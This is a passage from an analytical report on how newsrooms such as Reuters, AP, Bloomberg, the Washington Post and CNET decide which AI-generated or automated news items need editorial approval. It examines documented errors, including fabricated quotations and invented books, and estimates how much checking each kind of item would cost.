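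None of the six triggers would have held the brewery item. A publisher should add business closures and bankruptcies to the list, and have the software search the publisher's archive for the latest story about the business before an editor sees the item. The Statesman's February article was in the archive. An editor who saw it would have had a good chance of catching the mistake, but a second approval without it would probably have achieved nothing.

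The attack on Shambaugh would probably have got past all six as well, because it alleged prejudice and gatekeeping, which aren't crimes. A broader trigger could hold anything likely to make readers think worse of a named person. A language model could apply that test, but the test would also stop a report that a goalkeeper let in five goals. I would therefore exempt items in which every statement about a person comes from an official data feed through a template that an editor has approved. Such a template can get the score wrong, but it can't add an accusation of prejudice. When a language model writes freely about named people, anything discreditable should wait for an editor.

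Some held items can go out at once without the name. A report that police have arrested a man after a woman's disappearance gives most readers what they need, and the name can follow after an editor has checked it. The editor also has to remove the photograph and anything else that identifies him, which in a small town includes a description like "the owner of the bakery on Main Street". Leaving out names at first would also have helped with Citizen's alerts, which exposed people's names before staff removed them.

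## What newsrooms publish without approval, and what they hold

Holding items by name and topic suits a general news site. Reuters, the international news agency, instead decides mostly by the format of the source. When a company's results or a country's inflation rate arrives as numbers in labelled fields, software can publish an alert without human review. When the news is in the prose of a press release, a language model drafts the alert and a journalist decides whether to send it.

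### Reuters

Reuters produced its first fully automated alerts in the 1990s. By 2023 it was publishing more than 1,000 pieces of economic data a month without human intervention and had been sending automatic alerts on company results for about 15 years, according to a staff memo in Roush's *What Reuters is telling its journalists about using artificial intelligence* (2023). For these items, journalists approve the system in advance rather than each alert.

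Press releases are harder, because a chief executive's departure may be in the ninth paragraph under a cheerful headline. Reuters handles them with a tool called Fact Genie. A Reuters product manager says in the interview that Gupta reproduces that about 100,000 releases come in every day. Software discards the ones that don't look newsworthy, and a language model scans the rest and suggests alerts. When a journalist clicks to approve an alert, the screen highlights the passage it came from, according to ZenML's *Global News Organization's AI-Powered Content Production and Verification System*, which summarises a podcast interview with Jane Barrett of Reuters. Barrett says in Reuters' *AI and the Future of News* that the highlighting is meant to help journalists check quickly.

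If quarterly profit rose to $42 million from $24 million and the model drafts an alert giving the profit as $24 million, the highlighted sentence from the release makes the mistake obvious. But if $30 million of the $42 million came from selling an office building, and the release mentions the sale only on page six, an alert that omits the sale will still match the highlighted passage. Highlighting also can't expose a hoax release, because the alert will match the false text.

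The check can also last only a few seconds. Chris Peters, the agency's speed editor, told Gupta's interviewer that Fact Genie scans a document in under five seconds and that the first alert often goes out within six. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) report in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* that some of the agency's alerts take six to eight seconds. If the scan takes nearly five seconds, the journalist has one to three seconds left, which is enough to compare one number with one highlighted sentence but not to read a press release. Reuters aims to publish key alerts within 30 seconds, so journalists presumably spend longer checking other alerts.

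Reuters may have time for longer checks on its business alerts. It publishes around 100,000 a month, but Peters says 250 to 300 journalists work on them. The table divides the work among 275.

| Time per check | Total per month | Per journalist per month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | About 220 hours | About 48 minutes |
| 2 minutes | About 3,300 hours | About 12 hours |

These totals are too high, because some of the 100,000 are automatic alerts that nobody checks, and even twelve hours a month each would be manageable. The main obstacle to a two-minute check is the delay. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that traders can lose significant sums if news of a central bank decision arrives even 30 seconds late.

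A very quick check can still be worth making. In the earlier example of a company results headline, sign-off cost $100 and the expected harm from errors was $50, so publishing without review was cheaper. Suppose the $100 was for a two-minute check and the cost falls in proportion to the time. An eight-second check then costs about $6.70, and it pays for itself if it catches more than about 13 percent of serious errors. Comparing a number with its source could plausibly do that. (Traders probably pay most for the first few seconds, though, so the true cost of the quick check is higher than this.)

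Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think Reuters may be well placed to manage the risk because traders quickly notice wrong information. But some traders find out that an alert is wrong by losing money on it, so this helps more with the next alert than with the wrong one. According to Broadcast, Barrett said at the London AI Summit that Reuters has also had a person reviewing the alerts and marking inaccurate or irrelevant ones to improve the model.

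By March 2026 Fact Genie was also drafting some "urgents", the first few paragraphs of a breaking story. Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*, quotes the editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, as saying that a person makes sure each one is correct before it goes out. Galloni's second reason for keeping people involved is that the tools have "real trouble prioritising" when hundreds of companies report. A journalist approving alerts is therefore choosing what matters as well as looking for mistakes, and is likely to do one of those jobs less well with only three seconds for both.

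### The same screen without the journalist

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells financial firms a terminal that carries Reuters news. The terminal also carries News Briefs, which are short summaries of company announcements. A language model writes the summaries, and nobody checks them. LSEG's *News Briefs* reports an output of more than 1,700 items per business day. Each brief has a disclaimer, a code meaning that AI generated it "without human review", and either a link to the original document or enough detail to find it.

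Reuters Super Summaries, which appear on the same terminal, are longer items about company earnings, and journalists oversee every one before publication, according to LSEG's *Reuters Super Summaries*. They launched in July 2025 and have extended Reuters earnings coverage to more than 3,600 additional companies, according to the agency's technology chief (Ramachandran, *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*). A customer can therefore see an AI-written item about a company that a journalist has read next to one that nobody has read.

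The code on the unread items is more useful than an ordinary label because a trading firm can program its software to ignore those items or wait for confirmation, but it protects only the firms that do so. The link is useful to a person who has time to click on it.

News Briefs seems to cover too wide a range of subjects. The service covers earnings and dividends, but also bankruptcies, lawsuits, fines and product recalls, and it is expanding to 60,000 private companies. A false bankruptcy report once wiped $1.2 billion off the market value of United Airlines' parent company in minutes. For a small private company, which has no share price to recover, the damage could come from suppliers who stop giving it credit.

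Checking all 1,700 briefs for two minutes each would take about 57 hours a day, or seven people working full time. If 5 percent of the briefs concern bankruptcies, lawsuits or fines, checking only those would take less than three hours. LSEG's product sheet gives no error rate for the service, so a customer can't tell whether the other 95 percent are safe to publish unchecked. But delaying the briefs on many of the small companies would probably do little harm, since few people are waiting to trade on them.

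By contrast, Jack Lefley, editor-in-chief of the British news agency PA Media, told the same panel as Galloni that PA would not use AI to generate any copy for its wire, not even a summary of several press releases. RADAR, the local data service PA launched in 2018, closed in early 2026. Lefley's rule avoids the checking problem, but it limits PA to the companies its reporters have time to cover.

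### Earnings and school sport

AP moved in stages to publishing automated stories without human involvement. In 2014 it announced that automation could produce up to 4,400 earnings stories a quarter, compared with about 300 written by hand. When the system started that July, every automated story had "a human touch", and staff logged errors so that the software company, Automated Insights, could fix them. In October the stories began going out with no human intervention, according to The Verge Today. AP expected journalists to update or follow up 120 of the approximately 3,000 stories a quarter.

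People still looked at the numbers before each story was written, so "fully automated" describes only the later part of the process. AP's data came from Zacks Investment Research, where analysts reviewed company filings, share prices and press releases to build the feed (Roush, 2015, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*). It makes sense to have a person at this stage, because an analyst reading the original filing can catch a wrong figure before it enters the feed.

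AP found that its automated stories had "far fewer errors" than its manual ones, and that almost all the remaining mistakes came from someone entering a wrong number at the start (AP's *Automated earnings stories multiply*). This is believable because reporters rewriting hundreds of press releases get tired and transpose digits. But "far fewer" could mean half as many or a twentieth as many, and because output rose tenfold, total errors may have risen. If the error rate fell from 3 percent to 1 percent, for instance, AP would have gone from 9 wrong stories a quarter to 30.

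The comparison with manual stories also doesn't show whether an editor should read the automated ones. To decide that, AP would need to know how many errors an editor would catch and how much harm the delay would do. AP must have learned some of this during the three months of full checking in 2014, and the information would be very useful to other publishers.

Those three months of checking could not expose every fault. The Netflix stock-split mistake came in July 2015, well after the checking had ended. If an unusual event affects one story in 5,000, a trial of 3,000 stories has about a 45 percent chance of including it. A publisher can find more faults by also testing the software on invented cases, such as a stock split, a merger or a company with no revenue, and reading the resulting stories.

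Sports coverage looks even safer to automate than earnings coverage. Poynter (2014) reported that AP had for years automated a "good chunk" of its agate, the small-type listings of results. Little can go wrong in a results listing except a wrong score, but match reports contain sentences, which can be wrong in more ways.

In August 2023, Gannett's newspapers, including the Columbus Dispatch in Ohio, were publishing school match reports from an automated service called LedeAI. One soccer report contained the template's placeholders instead of the two teams' mascot names. Gannett paused the service after readers shared that report and mocked the stilted prose of others.

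An editor would have spotted the placeholders immediately, and so would a one-line automatic check that blocks any text containing a template's variable names. The check would be better, because paying editors to read hundreds of school match reports on a Friday night is expensive and the errors are mostly harmless. The mascot placeholders misled nobody about the match, and Gannett was badly embarrassed only because the mistake was funny.

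Published error rates for automated match reports are hard to find, so the main argument for publishing them without approval is that each error does little harm. Wrong scores are probably the most common serious mistake, and a publisher can catch some of them automatically by checking whether the quarter scores add up to the final score. A report that a 15-year-old has been seriously injured should wait for an editor, even though it arrives in the same feed.

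### Summaries of finished stories

Bloomberg News began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles in January 2025. By March 29, it had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to the New York Times report quoted in Roush's *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary was wrong about when broader tariffs would come. The Washington Times (2025) reported that another summary falsely said the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans.

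Bloomberg replied that 99 percent of its summaries met its editorial standards. Neither this figure nor the 36 corrections gives an error rate, and the two can't be compared. The 36 corrections include only errors that somebody noticed and corrected, and they come without a total number of summaries. Bloomberg didn't explain who judged the summaries behind the 99 percent figure, how many they read, or whether they counted the ones that journalists had deleted before publication. Its standards also cover more than accuracy, since it withdrew one summary for a missing attribution.

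The two figures fit very different situations. If 3,600 summaries had been published by then, the 36 corrections would be 1 percent of them, and Bloomberg would have found every bad one. If it had published 36,000, there would have been 360 bad ones. Journalists might have deleted the other 324 before anyone saw them, or they might all still have been online.

Bloomberg's journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, but this power isn't sign-off unless they have to look at every summary before it appears. In July 2026 Laura Zelenko, who oversees editorial standards there, called it a core principle that "nothing gets published without human oversight" (CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026)). Bloomberg may have tightened its process since the corrections, or "oversight" may include the power to remove a summary after publication.

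Reuters published more useful test results for a similar tool. *Iterative AI solution development and evaluation* (Schulz, 2025) reports that three editors judged AI-written bullets for 28 stories against bullets written by Reuters staff.

| Editors' judgment | AI-written | Staff-written |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91% | 82% |
| Partly accurate | 8% | 13% |
| Inaccurate | 1% | 5% |
| Missing information | 35% | 68% |
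| Good attribution | 85% | 90% |

The staff did worse on accuracy, so a person's summary of a story isn't a perfect standard. Their bullets left out more, partly because they didn't repeat the headline. The weakness of the AI bullets was attribution, which can be serious. Dropping the first two words from "Prosecutors say the company misled investors" could lead to a lawsuit.

Reuters then changed its instructions to the model so that it first picked the main topics, then found the relevant text and sources, and then wrote the bullets. The editors rated the short summaries 100 percent accurate and the long ones 97 percent, but found attribution acceptable in only 91 percent of the short ones. If this round was as small as the first, which had at most 84 separate judgments, 3 percent of short summaries could still be wrong despite the perfect accuracy score.

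So Reuters had good reason to keep journalists in charge of the bullets, and journalists used that control in an internal trial before the wider launch. One wrote in feedback that, of three suggested bullets, one was inaccurate and another was too close to the headline, so they used only the third. The tool still raised output, and bullets now appear on 94 percent of major stories, up from 33 percent, Ramachandran writes.

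Summaries are one of the easiest classes to check well. As with McClatchy's rewriting tool, the source is a finished story, and the person who wrote it is usually still at work and knows what it says. Reading three bullets takes perhaps 30 seconds, and the wait does almost no harm because the full article can be published before the summary. If Bloomberg had required the reporter to click "approve" on each summary, it could have avoided most of the corrections and kept most of the benefit.

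Longer rewrites take more checking. A research manager told Gupta's interviewer that Reuters' parent company found junior editors worked faster with one tool for writing synopses, but senior editors took longer because they reread the original and thought about the AI's choices. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call this kind of extra work a "verification tax". AI can still save time despite the checking. The BBC uses it to put local stories into its house style, which can take 30 minutes by hand, and a journalist approves every result. If that check took ten minutes, the BBC would still save up to twenty.

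### A different text for every listener

On December 10, 2025, the Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", an AI-voiced news briefing in its app. The software picks stories based on each listener's reading history, and the listener can change the topics, length and hosts. The Post's head of product, Bailey Kattleman, described the process to Chappell (2025) in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*. One language model turns a Post story into a short script, and a second checks the script for accuracy. The software then joins the scripts and reads them aloud.

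Within 48 hours, Post staff found invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). The second model had evidently let these through.

The company already knew that the scripts were poor. In three rounds of internal tests, between 68 and 84 percent of them failed, according to Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and were told to fail any they had doubts about so that the company would get the fullest possible list of problems. The failure rate therefore overstates the share of scripts with serious errors. But even if half the failures were due to excessive caution, more than a third of the scripts were unfit to publish.

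The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label saying the podcast was a work in progress, and promised to "iterate through the remaining issues".

A spokesperson defended this as the way companies build digital products, with a beta version first and a full launch only if customers like it. That approach suits a new menu or playback button better than news, because the people whose words the software invents haven't agreed to take part in the test. Customers are also poor judges of accuracy. Someone who hears a smooth, false quotation has no reason to complain, so the podcast could do well in beta despite many errors. The app advised listeners to check information against the original stories, but that is hard to do while driving and removes most of the reason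 for listening.

The Post could have run the beta with volunteers from its own staff, who would have recognised mistakes in their own stories. It could also have set a pass mark before the tests, say 98 percent publishable, and kept the podcast private until it met it.

Nobody could have approved every episode. If 10,000 people each get a different eight-minute briefing every day, listening to all of them would take about 1,330 hours a day, a full day's work for 167 people on eight-hour shifts. Approving every possible episode in advance is even less realistic, because an app that chooses five stories in order from a day's 150 can make about 71 billion different episodes.

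But those 71 billion episodes would contain only 150 stories. If the software writes one script per story and uses it for everyone, an editor can approve each script once. At three minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours, or one person's shift. The listener still gets a personal selection, and fixed phrases can link the stories. Kattleman's description suggests that the Post's software already worked story by story, so the change might not have needed much rebuilding.

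Requiring approval first limits variety. If each story has three hosting styles and two lengths, there are 900 scripts, which take 45 hours to check. A publisher could reduce the checking by changing only the voice and not the words. A story that nobody has had time to approve can stay out of the podcast until someone approves it.

Approving the parts doesn't work when the audience asks questions. Kattleman said listeners would soon be able to ask the podcast about what they had heard, and nobody can approve those answers before the questions are asked. News chatbots have the same problem. Martin Schori, former AI director of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions without the paper receiving a single email about it. Schori took this to mean that people find it useful. They may well, but the lack of emails is weak evidence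 that the answers are accurate. If 1 percent were wrong, that would be at least 70,000 wrong answers, and most of the people who got them would never find out.

For output like this, Poynter's template policy relies on safeguards, verified material and monitoring by editors. Limiting the software to the publisher's own articles removes many bad sources, but every Post podcast came from Post journalism and errors still appeared. Checking quotations word for word against the article would have stopped the invented ones. For stories that accuse a named person of something, the software could give the approved headline and a link instead of composing an answer.

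Monitoring finds frequent errors much faster than rare ones. Suppose editors read 100 randomly chosen answers a day. If 5 percent of all answers are wrong, the day's sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10 percent, and it could take the editors weeks to see an example. The sample is only useful if someone has the authority to act on it. Barrett told CJR that Reuters always keeps the ability to "hit the kill switch" on an AI tool. A publisher could decide in advance how many bad answers in a day would be enough to shut a tool off.

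Personalised publishing has one advantage over print when something goes wrong, because the publisher can record exactly what each person received and send a correction only to the 412 people who heard a false quotation. Targeting corrections this way requires the publisher to store every text and search for other versions of the same mistake, since the software may have worded it differently for each listener.

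Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* reported that the Post cut more than 300 of its 800 newsroom jobs in early 2026 and "all but eliminated" its audio department. The fate of the AI podcast is less clear. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* claims that the restructuring ended it along with the Post's human-made podcasts, but that is weak evidence. Language models have improved a lot since the tests, and a new version would probably fail far fewer of them, though the Post would have fewer people to check it.

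## Errors that editors approved or missed

Reuters, the BBC and McClatchy rely on journalists to stop bad text before readers see it, but the journalists sometimes let it through. Several of the best-documented failures involve articles that people wrote with AI tools, not articles produced by fully automated pipelines. They are still useful evidence because an editor approving a pipeline's output has to do the same kind of reading.

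Such cases show how checks fail but not how often, because the public doesn't see the errors that editors catch. Suppose editors at one newspaper catch 990 of the 1,000 serious errors in its drafts each year, and editors at another catch two of 12. Readers see ten errors in each paper, although the first paper's editors catch 99 percent of errors and the second's catch about 17 percent.

The public record of published errors is also incomplete. Tobitt, who keeps a running list of AI mishaps in journalism, asks readers to send in any she has missed. One error that nearly stayed private happened at The Daily Beast, a US news site that tried using AI to write "cheats", which are 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the error got through the site's guardrails. A magazine about journalism commissioned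 the article but never ran it, so few people would know of the error if Arana hadn't posted the article online. The mistakes that become famous tend to be funny or to happen at famous newspapers.

### Quotations that came from a tool

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published words written by an AI tool as a quotation from a March speech by Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. The quotation referred to members who had defected to the governing Liberals as "turncoats".

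A Times spokesperson said the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations. The quotation the Times printed was actually the tool's own summary, according to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

The paper's policy requires any use of generative AI to start with facts its journalists have vetted, and requires editors to review the result. The first requirement depends on the journalist already having the facts, but here the tool was supplying them. The second is weak protection against a false quotation, because editors normally trust that the reporter heard the words or read them somewhere reliable. This quotation was also plausible. In the April speech that the Times later quoted instead, Poilievre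 said that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, so an editor who knew Canadian politics well would have had little reason to doubt that he had also made a ruder remark.

The day after publication, a reader looked for the quotation in Poilievre's March speeches, which nobody at the paper had done. She couldn't find it and asked the reporter about it on the social network Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on May 1, 17 days after publication. The spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, before the correction.

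A publisher could require reporters to mark every quotation that a tool found and give its timestamp in the recording. An editor could then check each one in about a minute. Without the marks, the editor would have to check every quotation in every story, which few newsrooms have time for.

Editors can miss AI-generated quotations for weeks, even when they are attributed to local people. In 2024 a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming revealed that a new reporter at another local paper, the Cody Enterprise, had been using AI to write articles. The Enterprise then reviewed his two months of articles and found AI-generated quotations in seven of them, Fortune (2024) reported. Calling any of the people quoted would probably have exposed the problem, but editors rarely do that unless they already suspect something.

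### Articles that editors had already edited

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the technology site CNET published 77 personal-finance explainers drafted with an in-house AI tool. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed and fact-checked each one, according to a Futurism article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Thorbecke reported in *Plagued with errors* that editors had also written the outlines and added to the drafts. Yet CNET corrected 41 of the 77, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

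The best-known error was in an article on compound interest, which said that $10,000 deposited in an account paying 3 percent a year would earn $10,300 after one year. The deposit would actually earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. An editor who checked the sum would have got $10,300 and missed the misuse of "earn", but one who thought about the sentence would have noticed that it implied the customer's money would double in a year, which no savings account offers.

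The 77 AI articles made up about 1 percent of what CNET published in that period, or little more than one each working day, so the volume of AI text can't be the main reason editors missed the errors. The editors may have been busy with other work, or they may have trusted a fluent draft too much, which would be automation bias.

After Futurism pointed out the errors, CNET's money team audited all 77 articles and found more. So the team could find at least some of these mistakes when it looked for them, though senior editors also took part and the audit may have been much slower than the original editing. A publisher could get some of this benefit before publication by giving reviewers a specific task, such as working through every example as if the money were their own, instead of asking them to read and approve the article.

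Guglielmo said only a small number of the 41 corrected articles needed substantial correction. The minor problems included incomplete company names and vague language, and an audit of 77 explainers written by people might also have found plenty of those. CNET's audit is better evidence than most because it covered every article in the trial, not just the ones that readers complained about. But it can't show what share of errors the editors caught, because that would require knowing how many they removed before publication.

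Some articles also contained phrases too close to other people's work. According to Plagiarism Today's *CNET's AI Plagiarism Debacle*, Guglielmo said that in a handful of stories, either the editor hadn't used CNET's plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying. CNET apparently couldn't tell which had happened, and the two faults need different fixes. Publishing software can show which fault occurred if it blocks each article until the checker has run and saves the result.

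A byline is poor evidence that the person named read the article. In September 2026, a journalist accused Cleveland.com, an Ohio news site, of putting her byline on an AI-produced article without her knowledge while she was on her honeymoon (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*). Publishers that want to know who approved an item should record who opened it, when, and for how long.

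### More text for the same editors

McClatchy calls its rewriting tool the content scaling agent. An editor at one of its papers can give the tool a finished story about, say, a school district and get back a version aimed at parents. The company told the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

In April 2026, the Bee used it to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who has since resigned. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). After someone noticed, the Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

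McClatchy's account is different. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication. He said an editor later changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even if that is all that happened, the reviewers of a story about sexual assault had approved a sentence that left readers unsure who was alleging what.

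This case shows that reviewers can miss errors even in summaries and rewrites, which are usually among the easiest items to check. The reviewers knew the material better than anyone, but that may have made the error harder to notice, because people who already know what a sentence should mean can miss a mistake in it. Comparing the facts one at a time might not have helped either, because each detail could appear in the original story and still be attributed to the wrong woman in the new version. When a story has several anonymous witnesses, a better check is to label them A, B, C and D in the source and have the reviewer write the right letter beside each claim in the new version.

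CJR suggests that workload may have contributed to the failure, since reporters now have to check machine-written versions of their own work for errors they would never have made, but it's unclear how much. The Bee's AI-produced evening roundups have also got the days of the week wrong. Software could catch these mistakes by checking each weekday against a calendar, leaving reviewers more time for the witnesses.

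The Bee's journalists had raised the workload problem before the Swalwell article, during their protest over bylines. By TheWrap's count, 31 of the union's 35 members joined the protest. Their main objection was that the paper was using their credibility, but Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, also told CapRadio, the local public radio station, that editors would be "even more swamped" and that the stories reporters cared about most would suffer.

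A publisher can easily overlook that harm when deciding whether a tool is worthwhile. In an invented example, an editor has eight hours for twelve stories, or 40 minutes each. Eight AI versions then arrive that take 15 minutes each to check, which leaves 30 minutes for each original story. If the catch rate on those stories falls from 80 to 75 percent, and one story in fifty contains a serious error that would cost $20,000 if published, the expected loss rises by $240 a day. The errors would appear in stories with no AI label, so nobody would connect them to the tool.

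After the protest, one of the tool's stories ran with the label "edited by Sacramento Bee staff". This respected the reporters' wishes but left no particular person visibly responsible for the text. The paper could fix that by naming the editor who approved each version.

On October 8, 2026, one reporter's name appeared on at least 52 articles on the business news site Quartz, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). The articles totalled perhaps 20,000 words and ranged from stock prices and cybersecurity to the best dog breeds for children. Most of the site's articles appear to be AI-assisted rewrites of other outlets' work. A detection tool classed two of the articles as entirely AI-written and another as mostly AI-written, though such tools can't prove how an article was written.

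Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each, including choosing the subject and producing the draft. One person could read all 20,000 words in around an hour and a half. But if each article contained ten facts and each fact took one minute to check, checking alone would take eight hours and 40 minutes. Either other people at Quartz do much of this work or most of the facts go unchecked.

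Hobson (2026) rightly points out in *Quartz after the obituary* that volume alone is weak evidence about accuracy. Current language models can rewrite a reliable article fairly easily, so the error rate could be low. An outsider could check by comparing 200 of the rewrites with their source articles. However, errors at Quartz are harder to correct because it gives no email address for the reporter, whereas the reader who questioned the Poilievre quotation knew whom to ask.

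### Pages that arrived from outside

On Sunday, May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Ten of the 15 books on its recommended reading list didn't exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same guide.

A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers, and he hadn't checked the results. King Features had a strict policy against creating content with AI, but someone still has to check for violations. The company said the writer hadn't told it he used AI.

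Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the section either and that the company did not usually review inserts from King Features, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. The company had assumed that a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* recounts that the company's circulation department had arranged the deal to save money, and that chief executive Melissa Bell wrote that she had "quickly approved" continuing it without investigating the guides closely.

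Almost any check would have exposed the invented books on the list. CBS News found that only the last five of the 15 books were real. An editor who searched for the first title would have discovered the problem in under a minute, and one who picked two titles at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of hitting at least one invented book. The Atlantic also found made-up quotations and experts elsewhere in the guide, according to eWeek.

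A book blogger discovered the problem and posted a photo of the list on Instagram on Monday evening. Someone shared it on Bluesky just after six the next morning, and the Sun-Times first responded at 9:19, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The newspaper could replace the section in its electronic edition, but not in the copies already in people's homes.

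At Chicago Public Media, a standards team and newsroom editors now review licensed material before publication. Reviewing a 64-page guide at ten minutes a page would take about eleven hours. That seems reasonable for a section the paper has weeks to prepare, and a delay would do almost no harm because readers don't urgently need leisure advice. The reviewers should begin with names, titles and quotations, because those are quick to look up.

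Bell's long apology also needed a correction because it misidentified the comics the paper buys from King Features. People make factual errors without AI, even when they know their work is under scrutiny.

Sometimes another department catches an error that editors miss. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. Tobitt reports that nothing about the writer seemed suspicious until an invoice arrived that didn't match the author's name. Editors had judged the column by its text, which evidently met their standards. Confirming a new contributor's identity before publication would take longer than reading the column, but a publisher needs to do it only once for each writer.

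### What the draft left out

An editor who checks every sentence in a draft can still miss an omission. On September 8, 2024, the US soccer player Alex Morgan, a two-time World Cup winner, played her last professional match. The sports network ESPN ran a 215-word AI-generated report of the match that praised one of her teammates but never mentioned her, according to Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media.

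ESPN had said a human editor would review each AI-generated report for quality and accuracy. The software works from match data, transcripts or both. If it had only data for this match, that data would have included Morgan's 15 minutes on the field and the penalty she took, but probably not her retirement. An editor who compared the report with the data would have found no error.

It's unclear whether the editor failed to notice the omission or thought it didn't matter. ESPN had a separate article about Morgan's farewell, with a link beside the match report, so the editor might reasonably have left her out of the report. But ESPN added her at 8:59 the next morning, about twelve hours after publishing the report, which suggests that someone decided the omission was a mistake.

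The harm was small, but the same weakness matters much more in a crime story that reports a charge and leaves out the acquittal. As with the brewery list, rereading the draft more carefully won't reveal such omissions, but searching the publisher's own stories might. Here, the software could have shown the editor ESPN's headline about Morgan next to the draft.

The Norwegian News Agency's rule against automating reports of exceptional matches would also have worked, but only if a person or a program had first recognised the match as exceptional, and the score doesn't show that a player is retiring. A sports desk could keep a short list of upcoming farewells, debuts and possible records, and hold the reports of those matches for a reporter.

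### Two editors and one source

The Associated Press made an alarming error in 2022 without using AI. On November 15, during Russia's war against Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodow. AP sent an alert in which a senior US intelligence official blamed Russian missiles. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend each other, so a Russian attack there could have widened the war. NATO officials later concluded that Ukrainian air defences had probably fired the missile.

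Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs the decision from the newsroom's Slack messages. At 1:32 p.m., a reporter passed on a tip from the official and described the source as "vetted" by a senior manager. An editor immediately asked whether AP could send an alert or needed confirmation first. The reporter replied that the decision was for someone more senior to make. He added that he was at a doctor's appointment and had told them everything he knew. A second editor decided to publish, and the alert went out at 1:41.

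The manager had approved this source for earlier stories but didn't know about the new tip. The second editor believed the manager had vetted it. She also wrote, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this", according to the Washington Post account, as relayed by IMI, a Ukrainian media institute.

The first editor had asked the right question, and AP already had a rule that answered it. The agency required more than one anonymous source unless an authoritative figure gave information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy", as The Post Millennial quotes the rule. A short tip that missiles had crossed the border was not nearly that detailed. But everyone involved could believe that somebody else had settled the question, because the reporter left the decision to the editors, and the editors relied on an approval that the manager hadn't given.

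Adding a third editor to the chat might not have helped, because that person would have read the same messages. Unlike the other officers on duty during Hawaii's false missile alert, the AP editors had no independent information, and Semafor found no sign that they tried to get any.

AP fired the reporter, saying it doesn't base such decisions on isolated incidents, and told the Post it didn't expect to discipline the editors. Editor & Publisher reported that AP also began reviewing its standards for anonymous sources. Firing one person does little to prevent the next misunderstanding. An alert system could do more by requiring the editor to enter the second source, or the name of the manager who approved this story, before the send button works. The software couldn't tell whether the entry was true, but having to type the manager's name would have given the editor a good reason to call him.

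Time pressure made these problems worse. AP sent the alert nine minutes after the tip, and if a news agency waits to confirm a story this big, a rival may publish it first. But the alert also said that Polish leaders were holding an emergency meeting. If AP had confirmed that part, it could have published it immediately and held the sentence about Russian missiles.

A second anonymous American official might not have prevented the error. Semafor notes that the tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the first minutes after the explosion, in which case another official could have sincerely repeated the mistake. The first editor's message had suggested a better source, Poland. Officials there might not have known yet who had fired the missile, but an answer of "we don't know" would have been enough reason to hold the alert.

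## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

Experimenters can measure how often people catch errors by putting known errors into a text, which is necessary because the rate can't be calculated from published mistakes. In recent experiments, people caught between about 30 and 80 percent of errors, depending largely on the kind of error and what the reviewer could see next to the text.

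### What a reviewer has to find

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from documents the user uploads. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 of these documents (ChatGPT could take only 100) and asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to one that required page numbers in the answer.

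One of the researchers then checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve contained at least one error, with a rate of 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. Mostly, the tools overinterpreted their sources. They described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that, or presented a senator's opinion as a fact about TikTok. In one of the worst errors, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never mentioned. The tools also made up a few quotations, but they seldom got a name or a number wrong.

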